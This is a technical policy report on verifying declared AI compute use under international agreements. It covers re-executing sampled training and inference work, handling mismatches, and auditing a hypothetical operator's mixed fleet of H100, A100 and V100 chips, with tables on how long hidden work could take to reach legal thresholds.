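Baker and colleagues describe several ways to make suspect accelerators safer to use. The verifier could surround them with processors and network parts from its own suppliers, run the same test on several makes of chip, and compare the chips' physical behaviour with a model of how they should behave. It could also take apart a random sample of the chips and scan them layer by layer. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, but a laboratory could save time by scanning different layers of several copies at once. Taking the chips apart destroys them, and the scans could still miss the chemical changes that Cankaya mentions.

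It would be safer for the verifier not to use the operator's chip model at all. The operator could convert its code to run on the verifier's hardware, but rounding might make the results differ slightly. Cankaya argues that an exact match doesn't require identical chips, because software can reproduce the original order of additions from the recorded settings. He has demonstrated this for a model with 4 billion parameters, but hasn't yet optimised the program for speed.

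Speed could be a serious limitation. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that fully emulating an AI chip would take around 10,000 times as long as using the real one. Reproducing only the order of additions may be much faster, but this would need to be measured for a large model.

For most audits, the best solution is probably a few servers of the same type as the operator's, plus different hardware for cross-checks. The verifier could choose the matching servers at random from the audited cluster, which would also provide legacy accelerators that are no longer on sale. Matching chips would also make the energy estimates described earlier more precise. However, these servers would have the same hidden flaws as the rest of the fleet, so the verifier shouldn't rely on them alone.

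### How large the site has to be

Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a verification system only if it costs less than 10 per cent, and ideally less than 1 per cent, as much as the hardware it monitors. That budget has to cover the neutral cluster as well as the taps and other equipment.

Checking inference needs little computing capacity. Under the sampling rule given earlier, 3,000 random checks detect a false share of 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent probability. If each check runs a 100-billion-parameter model over 2,000 tokens, the 3,000 checks take 1.2 × 10^18 operations, or about 16 minutes on a server with eight A100s at half their peak speed. Generating the text again one token at a time might take three to five times as long, which would still allow a daily audit.

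Checking training takes far more compute. In the earlier example, a cluster of 10,000 A100s trained a 100-billion-parameter model within a month, and re-running 30 of the 1,000 segments took 135,000 chip-hours. To finish that re-run within another month, each party would need 188 A100s, so three parties would need 564, or 5.6 per cent of the audited cluster.

Shorter segments reduce the hardware needed. If the operator saves ten times as many checkpoints, each segment takes a tenth as long to re-run, and checking 30 random segments is still just as likely to reveal that a tenth of all segments are false. The computation would then need only 19 A100s per party. But each checkpoint is 1.2 terabytes, and training also needs memory for gradients and intermediate values, so a more realistic minimum is three servers with a total of 24 80 GB A100s.

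| Segments in the run | Segments re-run | False share found with about 95% probability | A100s for three parties | Share of the audited fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 10% | 564 | 5.6% |
| 10,000 | 30 | 10% | 72 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 1% | 564 | 5.6% |

The middle option meets the 1 per cent target if the share of chips roughly matches the share of hardware cost. The operator would have to store 12 petabytes of checkpoints, which would cost around €210,000 at the disk prices assumed earlier for the network tap. It would also have to save a checkpoint about every three minutes, which could slow training on an old storage network. Guards and the building would cost extra.

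The checks can find only a 10 per cent false share, but their effect adds up over time. To explain away 10^24 FLOP by inventing whole segments, an operator would need to invent the equivalent of about 40 per cent of one month's segments, whether all at once or spread over several similar runs. With 30 checks a month, about 12 would be expected to hit a false segment, and the chance that none did would be less than 1 in 100,000. This assumes that re-running a false segment always reveals it. The checks also don't help detect a single false join between two runs, which needs the separate tests described earlier.

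### When a result doesn't match

The verifier can't tell from a failed match alone what caused it. Cankaya's examples of possible causes are an attempt to cheat, a cosmic ray that flips a bit and a mistake in the checking software. If the verifier treats every fault as a violation, false accusations could quickly destroy the agreement. But if both sides routinely dismiss mismatches as faults, an operator could cheat and blame a fault. The parties need to test the system on honest work first, record how often and why it fails, and agree on a procedure for handling mismatches before anyone makes an accusation.

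Suppose these tests show that 0.1 per cent of honest records don't match. With 3,000 checks a day, an honest operator would average three failures a day. If the parties agree to investigate only after ten failures in one day, and the faults are independent, honest work would trigger an investigation about once every two and a half years. If another 0.5 per cent of the records were false, the average would rise to 18 failures a day, and about 98 per cent of days would trigger an investigation. If another 0.1 per cent were false instead, only about 8 per cent of days would trigger one, but the chance of at least one investigation in a month would be about 93 per cent.

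Many faults can also share one cause, such as a bug in a new software version, so the first step should be to repeat the failed checks and look for a common cause. Missing data needs a stricter rule because the operator controls its own storage. Cankaya counts a missing record as an outright failure, so an honest operator needs backups in case a disk breaks.

If repeating the check doesn't resolve the matter, the parties could take a series of increasingly serious steps. Baker and colleagues suggest:

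1. The verifier asks for an explanation. Arms-control agreements have used permanent commissions of experts from both sides for this purpose.
2. It samples more heavily in the suspicious part of the cluster or the records.
3. The neutral cluster releases more information than usual. If necessary, selected people read the declarations, starting with the operator's own staff.
4. In an extreme case, the verifier asks the operator to switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation.

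They also mention partial penalties, which could discourage an operator from committing many small, ambiguous violations. The third step could eventually let the verifier read the operator's code, which would end confidentiality. The parties should therefore agree in advance on what evidence justifies each step and how long a pause may last. Otherwise, a verifier could cite repeated minor faults to demand access to the operator's secrets.

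### Existing prototypes and funding

Nuclear inspection offers a precedent for confidential checking. Cankaya describes CIVET, a system that analyses radiation readings from a warhead on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and shows the inspectors only whether the warhead passed. Re-running a language model is a much larger computation, and the program changes as models change.

A closer technical precedent is TrustGuard, in which a small device checks a processor's work before any output can leave. A prototype of the device, built on a configurable chip, took only 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough that formally proving it correct may be practical. But TrustGuard relies on one trusted checking device, whereas Cankaya's design needs several that belong to rivals. He still lists basic engineering questions about the neutral cluster as open, including how to install each party's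 machines, power them and load new programs without creating a route for leaks.

Baker and colleagues also list building small, mutually secured clusters as an open task. They report that funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, a proposal to attach secure monitoring devices to AI chips, and announced another $2–10 million in 2025 for hardware-enabled mechanisms generally. That money was for related hardware, not neutral clusters specifically. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with pilot programmes, then having leading security experts try to break the designs before anyone manufactures them in quantity.

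Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing if they signed an agreement today, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

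## Auditing a mixed fleet of older and commodity chips

Older chips provide only a small share of the world's AI computing capacity, but they make up a larger share of the hardware a verifier has to inspect. The quarterly estimates in *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, add up to about 1.02 million A100s from 2022 to late 2025, including the A800 version for China. These are 11 per cent of the NVIDIA chips in the database, but only 1.8 per cent of the capacity from all manufacturers, measured in H100 equivalents (a chip's peak rate for 8-bit operations divided by that of an H100).

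At half their peak BF16 speed, 1.02 million A100s could still perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP a year, enough for 500 training runs at a legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

The real share of older chips could be higher or lower. Epoch's list has no V100s (the generation before the A100), no consumer cards and no A100s sold before 2022. It also makes no deduction for retired chips, though Epoch AI thinks many sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service. By its estimates, operators bought about 70 per cent of the listed A100s in 2022, so most are now around four years old. (*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the peak of A100 production a year later, in 2023.)

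Research papers offer a rough guide to where older chips are still in use. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026*, from an investment firm, counts 15,327 mentions of the A100, compared with 9,823 of the H100 and H200. Mentions of the V100 fell by 34 per cent in a year. These figures suggest that a verifier will often find A100s at research sites, though they don't show how many chips are installed.

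### An operator with three halls

Consider an invented operator with three halls:

| Hall | Chips | Peak 16-bit rate (FLOP per second) | Declared work in a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hall | 4,000 H100s | 4 × 10^18 | Answering customers' requests |
| A100 hall | 10,000 A100s, connected by fibre | 3.1 × 10^18 | The training run of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP from earlier examples |
| Old hall | 4,000 V100s and 500 consumer cards, on copper and fibre | 5 × 10^17 for the V100s | Research jobs for several tenants |

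The H100s have enclaves, but the verifier doesn't trust the company that holds the keys. The old hall has about a quarter of the chips but less than a tenth of the capacity.

The next table shows what a verifier would have available for each type of hardware. Peak rates are in trillions of operations per second, and a dash means no figure or test was found.

| Hardware | Enclave | Peak by format | Links that can be tapped | Deterministic software | Matching chips for re-execution | Published verification tests |
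|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | None | FP16: 125 | Fibre between servers | – | From the audited hall | – |
| A100 | None | FP32: 19.5; TF32: 156; 16-bit: 312; INT8: 624 | Fibre between servers | RepOps, in FP32 on one GPU | From the audited hall | Energy bound, TOPLOC, DiFR, SAGE, chip counters |
| H100 and later | Yes | H100: about 1,000 in 16-bit, 2,000 in 8-bit. GB200, per GPU: 2,500 in 16-bit, 5,000 in 8-bit, 10,000 in 4-bit | Fibre between servers or racks | Deterministic kernels | From the audited hall, or new for recent models | DiFR, power probe, memory challenge, chip counters |
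| Consumer GPUs | None | – | Depends on the site's cabling | Recorded rounding or RepOps on a few models | Retail or second-hand | TOPLOC on the RTX 4090, chip counters |
| Google TPUs | – | v3: 123 in 16-bit. v7: 2.3 times an H100 in 8-bit | Links between pods | – | Google was the only direct buyer until 2026 | – |
| Huawei Ascend | – | 910B: about 0.35 times an H100 in 8-bit | – | – | – | – |

Even published peak rates can mislead a verifier. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) lists 312 trillion operations per second for an A100 but 5,000 trillion for a server with eight of them, which is twice what eight A100s should provide. The server figure probably assumes structured sparsity, a feature that skips some of the zeros in a matrix and, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), roughly doubles the peak BF16 rate. If a verifier used the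 higher figure for an ordinary training run, the run would seem to account for only half the chip-hours it should, even if the operator was honest.

### The new hall

The verifier can still collect attestation reports from the H100s. A report that contradicts the operator's declaration is a good reason to investigate. A report that matches the declaration shouldn't count towards explained chip-hours, because someone with the manufacturer's keys could have forged the report.

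The H100's performance counters already track operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips, but Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering a hostile operator. NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and firmware interfaces give access to them.

The main evidence should come from a tap on the outer links, since all the hall's declared work consists of producing answers that leave the building. The operator may have to switch off the enclaves' encryption so the neutral cluster can read the traffic later.

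The operator and verifier can both use H100s with the same software and batch-invariant kernels, so the verifier can require identical answers on re-execution. Rack meters can show when the chips are active, and the verifier can use a faster meter for the whole hall to look for the regular power cycle of large-scale training. Detecting that cycle would be more informative here than in the A100 hall because the operator has declared no training here.

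The operator might later replace the H100s with Blackwell chips. A GB200 performs 4-bit operations four times as fast as 16-bit ones, so more hidden operations could fit into the same unexplained time. The verifier would have to decide whether a forbidden run could use 4-bit arithmetic.

### The A100 hall

The best records here are the checkpoints from the declared training run. Taps on the storage links can hash each one as the cluster saves it. If the fibre has enough spare signal, the verifier can also record a random sample of the traffic between groups of servers.

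The operator should save enough checkpoints to divide the run into about 10,000 segments. Each party can then re-run 30 segments on 24 A100s chosen at random from the hall. Using the same type of chip matters because the published measurements of deterministic training come from H100s. Before checking the operator's work, the parties should repeat a known job several times and measure how much the results of honest runs vary.

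The re-run also shows how fast the program runs. If it reaches an MFU of 35 per cent, the declared run accounts for 88 per cent of the month, leaving 12 per cent unexplained. The operator may have submitted a slower program than the one it used, so the verifier should also compare the re-run's power pattern with the original's.

Rack meters are enough for the physical checks at first. More precise meters on every chip can wait until the verifier can learn the chips' clock speed.

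### The old hall

Tapping every connection in the old hall would be difficult because passive splitters don't work on copper. Cankaya estimates that the equipment for tapping a modern copper link delays a signal by about 60 nanoseconds on each pass. Slower, older links may be easier to tap, but the equipment would still have to work with several kinds of cable.

Recording what enters and leaves the hall is more practical. Inspectors can trace every cable that crosses the boundary, remove unnecessary ones and tap the rest. The hall should also have its own network. Cankaya prefers physical separation because the location of a wire is stronger evidence than the labels on its traffic.

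Inside the hall, the verifier depends mostly on job records. It can re-run samples of the recorded work, including parts of simulations, on V100s taken from the racks, once it has measured how much their results normally vary. If the racks have no meters, the verifier should install them, but jobs scattered across many servers will make most racks look busy even when many chips are idle.

The consumer cards need separate reference measurements. RepOps and recorded rounding, which both need special software during the original run, have produced exact matches between different GPUs. Boniardi, Bishop and Haire of the computing network Lilypad therefore go too far when they conclude in *Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks* (2025) that exact re-execution can't verify GPU work.

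Boniardi and colleagues propose other checks, including comparing the meanings of two answers and teaching a model a secret response that identifies it. These could help a customer check whether a provider used roughly the right model. They are much less useful for compute accounting because a smaller model might give an answer with the same meaning using less computation. Another proposal relies on agreement among several nodes, which would prove little if one operator controlled them all.

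### Why old fleets leave gaps

Many older chips are at small sites. According to Epoch AI, owners other than the five largest cloud companies held 29 per cent of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Public records are a poor way to find all AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* could trace only 149,000 of the 350,000 H100s that Meta said it had.

An exemption for small sites might cover the old hall, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together.

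Small sites also make inspections less efficient. If ten of 400 sites took part in a violation, inspectors would have to visit about 80 at random for a 90 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the ten, and they would still have to recognise the violation when they got there. A single hall with as many chips as all 400 sites would need only one visit, though a much longer one.

Resale and repair create gaps in the inventory. When a chip leaves one operator's inventory, it should appear in another's, or inspectors should see it destroyed. A registry can track new chips from the factory onwards, and Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen factories could make the most advanced chips in 2023. But anyone starting a registry now would have to find the V100s and A100s through their current owners. Repair shops also need to report which parts they reused, since a chip from a broken server may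 still work.

Lost records are often impossible to replace. Hashing an old log today proves only that the log exists today. At half their peak speed, the 4,000 V100s could have performed about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP during two years without records. The parties may have to start the accounts on the day of the first inspection and state that earlier work is unverified.

Shared use makes it harder to tell whose work is missing. Billing records can show how many chip-hours each customer bought, but not what the customer did with them. Ansari describes a proposal in which cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at a set fraction of the legal threshold, without reading any code or data.

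This could work reasonably well in the old hall. A tenant with a tenth of the V100s would need about 15 months to reach 10^24 FLOP at half their peak speed. The greater risk is that several tenants are working together, or that one tenant rents chips from several companies. Ansari cites a calculation that training the language model BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could in theory have appeared as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. The verifier therefore needs to know who the tenants are, and to count the hours of any tenant who refuses all checks as unexplained.

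Even complete records can be hard to use if they depend on old software. When a vendor stops maintaining a driver or compiler, the old version may not run on new servers, and a newer one may change the results. The operator should save a copy of the full software setup, including the driver and libraries, while the machines still work. The neutral cluster can run this copy offline to limit the risk from security flaws that nobody will fix.

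### How soon a gap could matter

A percentage of unexplained time is easier to judge as a number of days before hidden work could reach a limit. For an energy-based limit on the A100 hall, the calculation is

*days* = *threshold* / (*hidden share* × *peak FLOP per day*)

At peak BF16 speed, 10,000 A100s perform 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP a day. The limits in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* would give these times:

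| Information or assumption | Hidden share | Days to 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Energy total and confirmed number format | 1.16 | 32 |
| The same, if hidden work uses a 16-bit format | 0.66 | 56 |
| Re-execution at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 109 |
| The same, if hidden work uses a 16-bit format | 0.23 | 161 |
| All the paper's conditions and assumptions | 0.059 | 629 |

Reaching 10^24 would take a tenth as long. These figures apply a single-chip result to a whole fleet, and the paper leaves open how to calculate the fleet's total correctly. They also count nominal operations rather than useful training. The times can therefore be used to compare the limits, but they don't predict when a model would be ready.

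The chip-hour accounts give a more useful estimate here. Suppose the verifier can't explain 8 per cent of the new hall's time and 40 per cent of the V100s' time, along with the 12 per cent in the A100 hall. If hidden training reached half the peak speed, the results would be:

| Hall | Unexplained time | Possible hidden FLOP per month | Days to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hall | 8% | 4.1 × 10^23 | About 720 |
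| A100 hall | 12% | 4.9 × 10^23 | About 620 |
| Old hall, V100s only | 40% | 2.6 × 10^23 | About 1,160 |
| All three | | 1.2 × 10^24 | About 260 |

No hall could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month by itself, but together they could in about 26 days. Using three types of chip for one run would be awkward and probably less efficient. Adding the gaps together is still safer, because some training methods can combine separate groups of chips that rarely communicate, and old chips could generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

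The 12 per cent gap in the A100 hall gives almost the same time as the strictest energy limit. The estimate from the gap depends on the re-run giving the right speed for the declared program, but doesn't require knowing the clock speed.

### When a hall can't be verified

The parties have five main options for a hall like the old one:

| Response | Possible hidden work on the V100s | Who bears the cost |
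|---|---|---|
| Count it as fully suspect | 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP per month | The operator, which has less room for gaps elsewhere |
| Restrict its connections | Much less per pod, but the same total if pods cooperate | The operator and tenants whose jobs need several servers |
| Seal it | None while the seals hold | The operator loses the use of the chips; the verifier pays for inspections |
| Retire it | None if inspectors see the chips destroyed | The operator, or a government that compensates it |
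| Accept a stated remainder | 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP per month | The verifier and other parties, which accept the risk |

Counting the old hall as fully suspect is simple, and it gives the operator a reason to improve its records. But in this example, the time for all three halls to reach 10^25 would fall from about 260 days to 190. An operator with a strict limit might then have to shut down the old hall anyway.

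Connection limits would let small research jobs continue. One pod of 128 V100s would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP at half its peak speed, but all the pods training a model together could reach it in 46 days. Ansari found no published analysis of how much bandwidth would prevent frontier training while still allowing legitimate high-performance computing. Connection limits should therefore come with another check, such as job records or regular memory wipes.

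Sealing is best for chips that the operator rarely uses. Inspectors would disconnect the power and network cables, seal the racks and check them from time to time. Sealing is easy to reverse, which may make it more acceptable than destroying the chips.

Retiring the older chips may cost less than one would expect from their number. About 200 Blackwell GPUs could match the 16-bit peak of all 4,000 V100s. At the $37,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes for a B200, they would cost $7.4 million, plus servers and networking. Replacing the 10,000 A100s would take about 1,250 GPUs and $46 million. It would also cut the chips' maximum power draw from 4 megawatts to 1.5, and the lower electricity bills would offset some of the cost.

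But newer chips aren't necessarily easier to verify. The verifier still wouldn't trust their enclaves, and a rack of 72 GPUs connected by copper would keep more traffic out of reach of the taps. If the operator sold the old chips instead of destroying them, the verifier would also have to track them to their next owner.

A stated remainder is reasonable when it is small compared with the threshold and the parties add up the remainders from all sites. It should have an expiry date, because algorithms improve. This option puts almost no burden on the operator, so the other parties might ask for better records or more frequent inspections in return.

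For this operator, sealing part of the old hall looks like the best first step. If the unexplained 40 per cent really was idle time, the operator can move its jobs onto 2,400 V100s and let inspectors seal the other 1,600. It would lose little useful capacity, and the old hall's gap would almost disappear.

The other two halls could still reach 10^24 FLOP in about 33 days, so a strict agreement would require better evidence from them as well. The new hall can do eight times as much computation as the V100s in the same time. Once the idle V100s are sealed, the verifier should therefore spend most of its effort on the newer chips.
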